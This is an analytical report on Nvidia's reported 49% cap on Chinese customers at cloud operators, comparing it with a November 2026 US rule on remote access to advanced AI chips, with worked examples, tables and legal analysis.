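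CNBC's report was mainly about companies that sell Nvidia's chips, not Nvidia itself. Two people familiar with the matter said these sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the computing power was going to Chinese companies. The sellers took this position after BIS announced the remote access rule. An operator that bought from one of them could therefore face a limit of zero, whatever share Nvidia allowed. It is unclear whether CNBC's sources also had first-hand knowledge of Nvidia's limit. Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC.

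Also on November 26, AFP covered a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). If that is correct, the 49% limit mattered much less in those countries by late November, because an operator there could not get new servers from those partners even if it had no Chinese customers. The report does not show that Nvidia had previously applied the limit there.

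Nvidia made several announcements about export compliance that month. With its quarterly results on November 17, it announced a standing board committee on national security and export controls, and said its trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing. He said the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge. He was predicting the committee's effects, not confirming an existing limit.

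Nvidia did not mention the limit when it announced Huang's resignation or when it reinstated him, although the press release on his reinstatement discussed export controls at some length. The company said that only independent directors would sit on the new committee, that it was looking for a chief compliance officer and that it would continue to cooperate with government investigations.

### How much others have confirmed

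Stan, Tom's Hardware, InternetUA and ServerNews all took their reports of the limit from the *Financial Times*, so they don't provide independent evidence that the newspaper was right. AFP did its own reporting, but only on Nvidia's response. CNBC is the only outlet that may have separately confirmed that Nvidia had set a limit of about half.

Even if CNBC did so, its account as summarized covers only the threshold and the refusal to sell. The other details come from the newspaper's five sources. These details include the claims that Nvidia gave the instruction orally, that it applied worldwide and only to new contracts, and that it was the first of its kind.

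Nvidia probably did give some instruction of this sort. Five people described it to a reputable newspaper, Nvidia did not deny it when given the chance, and CNBC later treated it as fact. Nvidia had also shown with Megaspeed that it was willing to cut off a customer. The exact terms are less certain, especially what the percentage measures.

No written version of the limit has become public, as one would expect if Nvidia gave it only orally. No cloud operator appears to have said on the record that it received the instruction. The published accounts also do not describe Nvidia turning down an order because too many of the buyer's customers were Chinese.

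## How a 49% limit could be measured and enforced

To check whether a cloud operator complies with the 49% limit, Nvidia has to decide what to count, which part of the operator's business to include and which customers are Chinese. It has not published answers to these questions.

How the limit is measured can matter more than the percentage. A hypothetical operator in Malaysia has 10,000 Nvidia chips, leases all of them to Chinese companies and orders 10,000 more.

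### Chips, revenue, hours or contracts

Suppose for now that only the new chips count. The operator leases 4,900 of them to one Chinese tenant and 1,700 to each of three non-Chinese tenants. The Chinese tenant pays $5 per chip per hour and keeps its chips busy 90% of the time. The others pay $4 and keep theirs busy 50% of the time. All the tenants pay for every hour, whether or not they use the chips.

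| What Nvidia counts | Chinese share | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 25% | Yes |
| Chips | 49% | Yes |
| Revenue | 54.6% | No |
| Hours of actual use | 63.4% | No |

The revenue share, for example, is (4,900 × 5) ÷ (4,900 × 5 + 5,100 × 4).

Contracts are the easiest to count but the least useful measure, because one contract may cover a single GPU and another a whole cluster. Chips are a better measure, and Nvidia often knows roughly how many an operator has. But a simple count gives an old H100 the same weight as a new B300, so Nvidia could weight each chip by its processing power.

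Revenue, the measure in Udinmwen's account, already appears in an operator's books. But it depends on prices and on when the operator records a payment. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes neoclouds that demand up to 100% of a contract's value in advance. An operator would normally spread that revenue over the life of the contract, but if Nvidia counted cash as it arrived, a single Chinese prepayment could put the operator over the limit for a quarter and well under it for the next three years.

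Hours of use come closest to measuring what Chinese companies get out of the chips. But the operator cannot control how much customers use the chips, and it could exceed the limit just because its other customers used them less in a given month.

The two reported versions of the limit also give different results when chips go unrented. If the three non-Chinese tenants in the example never sign, Chinese companies still rent only 49% of the new chips, which meets CNBC's version. But the operator then sells all of its services from those chips to a Chinese company, which breaks the *Financial Times* version. This could easily happen in a weak market. In late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

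BIS faced a similar measurement problem in January 2026, when it capped sales of H200-class chips to China at 50% of shipments to American customers. BIS's rule lets exporters measure the cap in units or in total performance, according to Morgan Lewis. An exporter that has shipped 100 chips to American customers can send 50 to China, which is a third of the combined total. Nvidia's 49% limit applies to the combined total, so an operator with 100 chips leased to non-Chinese tenants can lease 96 to Chinese ones. Nvidia's limit therefore allows nearly twice as much Chinese business for the same amount of other business.

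### New orders or the whole business

The hypothetical operator also has its original 10,000 chips, all with Chinese tenants. If Nvidia applies the limit only to new orders, the operator can rent 4,900 of its 10,000 new chips to Chinese companies and still comply. Chinese tenants then have 14,900 of its 20,000 chips, or 74.5%.

If the whole business counts, the operator needs enough non-Chinese tenants to balance the old leases as well. With C chips leased to Chinese companies and N to everyone else, the limit is:

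C ÷ (C + N) ≤ 0.49, or N ≥ C × 51 ÷ 49

For C = 10,000, N must be at least 10,409. The operator has ordered only 10,000 chips, so it would miss the target even if it leased all of them to non-Chinese companies. It could order 409 more, or wait for some old leases to expire and move 200 of those chips to non-Chinese tenants. Under CNBC's version, which allows up to half, leasing all 10,000 ordered chips to non-Chinese companies would be enough.

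The published accounts are unclear about whether existing business counts toward the 49%. The limit applies to new contracts, which suggests that only new business counts, but Tom's Hardware writes that operators must now track Chinese customers' share of their overall business. Both would be true if Nvidia checked an operator's whole business each time it ordered chips. Old leases could then continue, but they would count toward the limit whenever the operator placed a new order.

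Nvidia could also apply the limit to each data center, which would be much stricter for large companies. ServerNews reports that the Chinese company Tencent has agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle, an American software and cloud company. To stay within a company-wide limit, Oracle would need to rent about 104,000 chips to non-Chinese customers anywhere in the world. That should be easy for a company of its size, especially if "services" included its databases and other software. But a limit on each data center would rule out a site that served only Tencent.

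A company-wide limit also depends on which businesses count as one company. The hypothetical operator could merge with a neocloud that leased 10,409 chips to American companies, and the combined company would comply without moving any tenants.

### Room to grow

A percentage limit restricts an operator's mix of customers but not the total computing power that Chinese companies can rent from it. Under a 49% limit, an operator with 20,000 chips can lease 9,800 of them to Chinese tenants. If it grows to 200,000 chips, it can lease them 98,000, and they could train much larger models. The US remote access rule instead uses a fixed amount of computing power, regardless of the operator's size.

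Large operators with few Chinese customers could add the most Chinese business under the limit. One that leases 100,000 chips to non-Chinese companies and none to Chinese ones could lease about 96,000 more to Chinese tenants. Chinese companies probably rent far less than half of the world's Nvidia chips, so in principle all of them could rent from operators that comply. The limit might therefore move Chinese tenants from specialized operators to more diversified ones without greatly reducing the total number of chips they rent.

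### Who counts as Chinese

If Nvidia went by where a company is registered, the billions of dollars from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, would count as non-Chinese business. Apex is Chinese under the ultimate-parent test in the US chip rules. Checking where the parent is registered would not show this, because Alibaba Group's holding company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

The ultimate-parent test works well for wholly owned subsidiaries. It is harder to apply to a joint venture between a Chinese and a Malaysian company, or to a start-up whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore. ServerNews describes the other 51% as companies "not connected with China", which could exclude a Singaporean company with a small Chinese shareholder, but this wording is probably a loose paraphrase of the *Financial Times*.

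Nvidia could also classify business by where users are located. Work by a German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai would then count as Chinese business, while work by an Alibaba team in Singapore would not. This method makes some sense if the concern is who can log in from China, but very little if the concern is which companies end up with the trained models.

The Chinese share also depends on how Nvidia treats resellers. Suppose the hypothetical operator leases 4,900 of its new chips to Chinese companies and the other 5,100 to a Singaporean reseller, which rents 2,000 of them to Chinese customers. The Chinese share is 49% if Nvidia counts direct customers and 69% if it counts the companies that use the chips.

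Nvidia's compliance staff already have to apply the headquarters and ultimate-parent test to chip sales, so Nvidia most likely uses it for the 49% limit too, though no source confirms that it does.

### Control over supply

Nvidia may not have needed precise definitions. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) cites The Information, a technology news site, whose three sources said that Nvidia had not applied the limit as a rigid rule. If so, sales teams may weigh an operator's Chinese share alongside other factors when they decide who gets chips, so an operator at 55% might still get its order while one at 45% might not.

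Nvidia's main means of enforcement is its power to decide who gets its chips. SemiAnalysis reports that by early 2026 chip production, rather than data-center space, was limiting the growth of AI computing. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can favor some operators without formally punishing the others, for example by making an operator with too many Chinese tenants wait while a competitor expands. CNBC's account of the limit, as Stan summarizes it, mentions this kind of penalty, a refusal to sell.

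Nvidia can also stop sales by other companies. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that Dell and Supermicro told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Although the *Financial Times*' sources linked the stoppage to the new US rules, not the 49% limit, it suggests that an operator cannot easily avoid Nvidia's control by ordering from a server maker. But Megaspeed's order from Aivres during the sales ban suggests that this control is imperfect.

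This leverage depends on the operator wanting more chips. Until its hardware needs replacing, a company that has finished building has little to lose except Nvidia's technical support. The leverage also weakens if chips stop being scarce. By late November 2026, sellers were struggling to find buyers for some servers, and an operator that can buy from them has less reason to worry about its place in Nvidia's queue.

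### Nvidia's money

Nvidia also helps finance many of its customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for neoclouds. Besides investing in them, Nvidia sometimes promises to pay for computing power they cannot rent out. In 2025, for example, CoreWeave disclosed an agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. Such a promise, often called a backstop, makes a neocloud's income more predictable, so banks will lend it more money to buy chips.

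A company that provides this much support can attach conditions to it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* cites a report that Nvidia had told cloud providers to lease its GPUs only to customers Nvidia approved. Nvidia denied that it had paused the initiative after complaints. Approving each customer would give Nvidia much more control than a percentage limit, because it could reject a Chinese customer even if the operator had no other Chinese customers.

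No source reports that Nvidia has used its financing to enforce the 49% limit, and doing so would be awkward. If Nvidia has promised to buy an operator's unsold capacity and then makes it turn away Chinese tenants, Nvidia may have to pay for the empty chips. The limit also hardly affects the best-known neoclouds Nvidia supports, such as CoreWeave, because they mostly serve American companies.

### Checking customers

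Nvidia cannot calculate an operator's Chinese share without information about the operator's customers. It has been asking for more of this information, starting with the "white list" of approved Asian buyers that the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026. According to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, Nvidia's staff visit data centers, verify contracts and interview the companies that use the chips. Neoclouds in particular failed the first review, though they could make changes and reapply. The US Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing.

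Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* explains that these checks were meant to find shell companies that existed only to forward hardware to China. An operator with 10,000 chips in its racks and real Chinese tenants could pass them and still break the 49% limit. But an inspector who has read the contracts and met the tenants has most of the information needed to calculate the Chinese share of the operator's business.

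Radar Digital's account of The Information's reporting links customer checks more closely to the limit and adds that Nvidia had begun asking for information about the chips' end users. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites another report by The Information that, by late November, neoclouds had to list their customers and the capacity each one needed before Nvidia would allocate any chips. With that list and a definition of "Chinese", Nvidia could quickly calculate each operator's Chinese share. However, Faisal links the demand to the US remote access rule, and Nvidia declined to comment.

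Nvidia would have to check who is behind the names on an operator's customer list, because the operator writes the list itself, some customers are resellers, and some may be shell companies that hide a Chinese owner. An operator's written assurance would not be enough either. After recent enforcement cases, Morgan Lewis warned exporters that a customer's self-certification does not outweigh clear signs that it is false. Nvidia would also have to exclude contracts between an operator's own subsidiaries, like those in Megaspeed's records, because they could make the operator's non-Chinese business look larger than it is.

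### Tracking the chips

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Nvidia has also developed optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in, but whether the monitoring program uses this software is unclear.

One way to estimate a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to respond to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A fast response therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one proves little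 because networks add their own delays.

Checking a chip's location by its response time helps to catch smugglers, but it is almost useless for the 49% limit, because chips rented offshore are where they are supposed to be. A chip in Malaysia responds just as quickly whether its tenant is in Beijing or Kuala Lumpur.

To check who uses the chips, Nvidia would need the operator's billing records and a right to inspect them. No report mentions an audit right connected with the limit. If Nvidia gave the instruction only orally, the operator's written contract may not contain an audit right.

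### Whether the limit is legal

Nvidia would probably find it hard to sue an operator for breaking an oral limit. Commercial contracts often state that the written document is the whole agreement, and US law generally requires a written record of large sales of goods. In practice, Nvidia hardly needs to sue, because it can refuse the operator's next order.

Competition law determines whether Nvidia may refuse for this reason. The main press accounts of the limit quote no competition lawyers, so how that law would apply can only be inferred.

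In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but companies have more freedom when they act alone. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may announce its terms and refuse to sell to anyone who ignores them, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Nvidia's limit fits this description if Nvidia only stops selling to operators that exceed it. If an operator promises to comply in return for chips, the two may have made an agreement, but courts would normally weigh the agreement's harm to competition against the business reasons for it.

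An operator would find that harm difficult to prove. The limit does not stop it from buying chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, and a customer that Nvidia turns away may well do so. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* similarly argued that the earlier checks would send business to Chinese chipmakers. The Sherman Act also excludes most harm that occurs entirely abroad, such as a Malaysian operator's loss of a Chinese tenant. US anti-boycott rules do not help the operator either, because they target boycotts organized by foreign governments.

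EU law is stricter with dominant companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists, as an example of abuse, treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. A European operator with many Chinese tenants might complain that Nvidia had refused it chips while supplying a competitor. Nvidia could answer that it was trying to prevent illegal diversion, but a percentage limit is a crude way to do that because it could exclude an operator with many harmless tenants and allow one with a single dangerous tenant. The EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, probably does not matter, because its list of mainly American measures on Cuba and Iran does not include US chip controls.

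The legal risk is probably greatest in China. Free Malaysia Today's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities had accused Nvidia a few days earlier of violating the country's anti-monopoly law. That case concerned Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which China had approved in 2020 on conditions that included supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The anti-monopoly law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. Chinese authorities could easily cite a limit that singles out Chinese customers in such a dispute.

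China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is a separate risk. It forbids organizations to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory restrictions that foreign governments impose on Chinese companies, and it lets those companies sue. The law might well apply if the US government asked for the limit. If Nvidia came up with the limit on its own, there may be no foreign government measure to carry out, although China could still put Nvidia on its "unreliable entity" list for discriminating against Chinese companies. In an American or European competition case, by contrast, Nvidia could defend itself more easily if a government had ordered the limit.

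### Why Nvidia may have avoided writing it down

These risks are one possible reason for giving the instruction orally. A written quota for Chinese customers would be useful evidence for a Chinese regulator or a European operator, and it could help Nvidia's critics in Washington. Under export-control law, as Morgan Lewis explains, a company can "know" about a violation if it was aware of a high probability of one. A file of percentages and customer names could therefore also be used to show how much Nvidia knew.

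But an oral instruction gives only limited protection. Operators take notes, sales staff write emails about what they told customers, and a court can question both. Nvidia has also reportedly been collecting customer lists, which a company would not do if its main aim was to avoid knowing who used its chips.

A simpler explanation is that Nvidia wanted to be able to make exceptions for important customers or try different percentages without revising a published policy. This fits The Information's report that Nvidia did not apply the limit rigidly. Nvidia has not given a reason, and it may have had both motives.

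## The US license rule of November 2026 compared with Nvidia's limit

On November 16, 2026, less than two weeks after the *Financial Times* reported Nvidia's spoken limit, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a written rule restricting the same business. The remote access rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it.

The rule uses a fixed amount of computing power instead of a percentage. An exporter needs a license to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. An operator with 10,000 H100s can therefore meet Nvidia's limit while giving Chinese companies more than six times the US threshold. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, even if the data centers there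 have no Chinese customers.

### How the government issued the rule

BIS normally writes its own regulations, but its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written this one and directed its release. It did not explain why. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

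The 132-page document is an "interim final rule", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Companies have 60 days to comment, but the sixtieth day is a federal holiday, so the deadline is January 19, 2027. BIS can then revise the rule.

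### Who needs a license

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24. It is an end-use control, so it depends on what a buyer will do with a chip as well as where the chip is going. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to it, give these conditions:

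- A company exports an advanced AI chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
- The company has "knowledge" that the chip is for a data center that will give Chinese companies direct or indirect access to computing power.
- The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

The rule also covers computers that contain the chips, as well as related software and technology. It treats a company as Chinese if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong. Companies from Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, such as Iran and North Korea, face the same restriction.

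Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 1,000 H100s to a Japanese cloud operator, which has agreed to rent them all to a developer in Beijing. The server maker now needs a US license, but the developer does not because it never receives a chip. Before November 19, nobody in this chain would have needed a license, as long as the operator was really buying for itself.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial for chips that a Chinese-owned company wants to buy abroad. In principle, the Beijing developer therefore has a better chance of renting chips in Japan than of getting them for its own Japanese subsidiary. The difference in practice depends on how many licenses BIS grants.

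### What an exporter has to know

The server maker needs a license only if it knows of the Chinese customers at the time of the sale. Awareness of a high probability that the operator has such customers counts as knowledge, so the server maker cannot protect itself by not asking whom the operator serves, especially if the operator's only announced customer is Chinese.

The rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centers and chip exporters, including checks on who owns their customers directly or indirectly. An exporter that made these checks but was deceived by a convincing shell company would have a good argument that it lacked knowledge. The word "indirect" also covers resellers. If the Japanese operator rents its chips to a Singaporean firm that rents them on to Beijing, the chips still count.

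Under the *de minimis* exemption, US export rules usually don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts account for no more than 25% of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters can no longer use this exemption if they know, at any point in the supply chain, that the product is for a data center above the threshold. AI chips account for most of a server's price, so few servers would have qualified anyway. The change could matter more for a prefabricated data center that a manufacturer sells complete with cooling and power equipment.

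### The threshold in chips

Aggregate TPP adds up the chips' scores, each of which is speed times bit length. Nvidia's published speeds, without the shortcut for data with many zeros, give these results:

| Chip | Operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 trillion (8-bit) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 |
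| B300 | About 15,000 trillion (4-bit) | About 60,000 | About 200 |

The B300's score is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers because only a chip's highest score counts. On 16-bit numbers, it performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 40,000. At the 4-bit score, three racks of 72 chips are enough to exceed the threshold. The 249 racks that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered in July 2025 would exceed it about 90 times over.

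These are small clusters by the standards of 2026. At realistic speeds, 758 H100s would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train the largest models, so the rule also covers many medium-sized projects.

TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A developer that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first does more than a hundred times as much computing. How busy the chips are doesn't matter either. The threshold is therefore easier to check than hours of use, since an inspector needs only the number and type of chips available to Chinese customers.

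The rule is less clear about whether to count several Chinese customers separately or together. Two companies with 500 H100s each have about 7.9 million TPP apiece and 15.8 million together. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster use the plural, and a cautious operator would add all its Chinese customers together.

### Linked data centers

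The rule counts "linked data centers" together, which prevents an operator from staying under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer over several of them. Linked data centers are facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five linked sites that each provide 700 H100s to Chinese companies have a total of 55.4 million TPP, more than four times the threshold. If the sites are not linked, each has 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold.

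Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might combine them, and to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects of public comment.

The test works better against training than against inference. Chips training one large model must constantly exchange results, so splitting the work between unlinked sites is slow and difficult. Inference, or answering users' questions, is easier to split because a developer can run a separate copy of its finished model at each site. A Chinese company could in principle build a large service this way from many small rentals, each below the threshold.

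### When an operator changes its customers

The license requirement can also apply long after a sale. Suppose the Japanese operator bought its 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent them to the developer in Beijing. The operator must get a license itself, even though it already owns the chips and isn't moving them.

BIS can require this because its regulations count a change in a product's use or user as a transfer within a country. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement covers whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. Nvidia has no comparable power over chips it has already sold, though it can refuse the operator's next order.

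This may be the part of the rule most open to a legal challenge. Regulating a server maker's shipment of chips to Japan is plainly BIS's job, but when an operator replaces one tenant with another, only data moves. The operator could cite the members of Congress who said, during the debate on the Remote Access Security Act, that existing law did not cover remote access. BIS could answer that it has long regulated changes in how people use exported goods.

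### Exceptions and existing customers

The remote access control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media user sees next. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese companies run some of the world's largest recommender systems, so this exception could be valuable to them.

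The exception will also be hard to police, because a company can use the same B300s to rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. To rely on it, an operator has to know what its tenants' programs do, which is much more intrusive to check than where their headquarters are.

Data centers that served Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule's publication have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and a pending application is not enough. Under the rule, those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period applies to the data centers, although Johnson describes it as applying to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day exemption if they meet certain conditions.

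### The five countries

The rule adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that applies whoever the data center's customers are. The government cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up elsewhere, such as in China. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

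Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need a license under this provision, but their suppliers must report the transactions (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption does not cover the remote access control, so an American operator in Malaysia must still monitor how much it rents to Chinese companies.

An order for 1,000 B300s, about five times the threshold, shows how the requirements combine:

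| Buyer | Tenants | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese operator in Japan | No Chinese companies | No |
| Japanese operator in Japan | All Chinese companies | Yes, under the remote access control |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | No Chinese companies | Yes, because of the country |
| American operator in Malaysia | No Chinese companies | No, but the supplier must report |
| American operator in Malaysia | All Chinese companies | Yes, under the remote access control |
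| Chinese-owned operator in either country | Any | Yes, under the headquarters rule of 2023 |

Nvidia's 49% limit is now a secondary concern for the Malaysian operator, because the operator needs the US government's permission for its next order even if every tenant is Malaysian.

In the rule, the Commerce Department also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It can also blacklist the companies involved. Governments in Southeast Asia therefore have their own reason to find out who uses the chips in their data centers.

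### Other changes in the same rule

BIS has formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier license requirements for several groups of countries and kept its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. It also deleted a control on AI model weights that it had never enforced. If a Chinese developer trains a model on rented chips abroad, its supplier may need a license for the chips, but that control no longer restricts downloading the trained model.

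Chip factories and the companies that package chips must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centers unless they can show otherwise. The rule also removes some of the ways of showing this for designers in countries that face a license requirement. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and having them made abroad. It does not directly affect rentals.

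### The two limits side by side

Consider an operator in Japan that has 10,000 H100s and rents 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. Its Chinese share is 49%, so it meets Nvidia's limit if Nvidia counts chips. Under the US rule, the calculation is:

4,900 × 15,832 = 77,576,800 TPP

77,576,800 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ 6.5

The operator is at six and a half times the US threshold. To stay below it, the operator could rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies, or 7.6% of its chips. If it grew to 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's limit would let it rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, but the US threshold would still be 757, less than 1% of its chips.

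Nvidia's limit is stricter for small operators. An operator that owns 700 H100s and rents all of them to a Chinese company stays below the US threshold but breaks Nvidia's limit. The two are about equally strict for an operator with 1,545 H100s, because 49% of that number is 757, which is about the US threshold. For B300s, the equivalent total is roughly 400 chips. Any operator large enough to matter for training advanced models has far more chips than that, so the US rule is much stricter for it.

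| | Nvidia's 49% limit | US remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Nvidia | Treasury and the National Security Council, through BIS |
| Legal force | Reportedly an oral business condition | Published regulation with the force of law |
| Unit | Share of services, revenue or chips, depending on the account | Computing power available to Chinese companies, in TPP |
| Chips | Nvidia's | All advanced AI chips under US export jurisdiction, including AMD's |
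| Location | Worldwide | Data centers outside the United States |
| Existing contracts | Exempt | License needed within 90 days |
| Above the limit | Nvidia may refuse to sell | BIS may grant a license |
| Penalty | Loss of chip supply | Fines, prison for willful violations, and export bans |

The rule and Nvidia's limit carry very different penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines without proving intent. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so a violation involving a $1 billion order could bring a fine of up to $2 billion.

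For rentals that began before the rule, however, the government's stated threat is similar to Nvidia's. An operator that misses the 90-day deadline faces restrictions on future exports, which would harm it only if it wants more chips or needs replacements.

The US rule applies to exports, so it depends on where the chips are. An American operator that buys chips for a data center in Virginia exports nothing. If it rents 5,000 of them to a company in Beijing, it appears to need no license under § 744.24, but the rental would count toward Nvidia's limit. Oracle has reportedly agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips to Tencent. The rule may not apply if those chips are in the United States, but if they are elsewhere, the deal is more than 130 times the rule's threshold even if they are all H100s.

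The rule narrows a loophole but doesn't close it. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts without a license, larger amounts with one, and apparently any amount inside the United States. Both a congressional press release (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026) and an NPR report (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026) describe the rule as closing the loophole.

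### Whether Nvidia saw the rule coming

Nvidia set its limit before the government published the rule, but it may well have expected one. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was finishing its work. Morrison Foerster writes that people had generally expected some of the changes.

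Nvidia follows export policy closely and must have thought restrictions on offshore rental were likely, because there had been public signs of them for most of the year. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, and BIS began asking applicants for H200 licenses to list certain remote users. By July the Commerce Department was overseeing Nvidia's checks on Asian buyers.

But if Nvidia had known the threshold, 49% would have been strange advice. An operator with 10,000 H100s could have followed it in October by signing Chinese tenants for 4,900 of them, and then needed a US license for those chips in November. To prepare its customers for this rule, Nvidia would have told them to limit Chinese tenants to a small number of chips or a small amount of computing power.

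The 49% figure might come from the 50% cap on chip sales to China that BIS set in January 2026, which Nvidia's staff already had to work with. It is just as likely that Nvidia wanted operators to do most of their business outside China and chose the highest whole percentage that would ensure this.

Nvidia also had reasons for the limit that did not depend on a new rule. US investigators had asked it for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, and it had an interest in avoiding another large customer that relied on Chinese tenants. A voluntary limit might also have helped persuade the government that a strict rule was unnecessary. Nvidia most likely expected some restriction but did not know its terms, though the evidence is circumstantial.

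### The dispute over past deals

In the rule, BIS also makes assertions about the legal status of rentals that took place before the rule existed. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". If the earlier rentals were illegal at the time, the government could still penalize operators such as Megaspeed, whose contracts with Chinese customers were worth billions of dollars.

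Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by another law firm, supports the operators' side. It cites BIS's 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions on cloud computing and concludes that before the new rule, US controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

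BIS had treated software similarly. If a company kept a program on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, BIS did not consider this an export so long as the users could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. In both cases BIS controlled the item itself rather than the benefit someone got from using it.

In the introduction to the new rule, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" and states that exporting advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China already required a license. The word "for" could support the argument that a customer like Apex, with its large deposits and claim on the hardware, was the real buyer.

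For an ordinary rental, the operators have the better argument. They could rely on two published opinions, and the government would have had little need to add a new section if the existing rules had already covered remote access.

The 90-day period lets an operator seek permission to continue a service, but it does not establish that the service was legal before. An operator that applies will presumably have to describe its Chinese customers and the computing power they use, and it may worry that investigators will also read the application.

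### Beijing's response

The Chinese government objected the day after the rule's release. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is China's usual term for American laws that apply in other countries. He said the United States was interfering with normal trade and scientific cooperation between China and third countries, and that China would take necessary measures to protect its interests.

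In a statement reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry went further, saying the rule went against a consensus between the two countries' leaders and calling for talks. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", but did not say what they would be.

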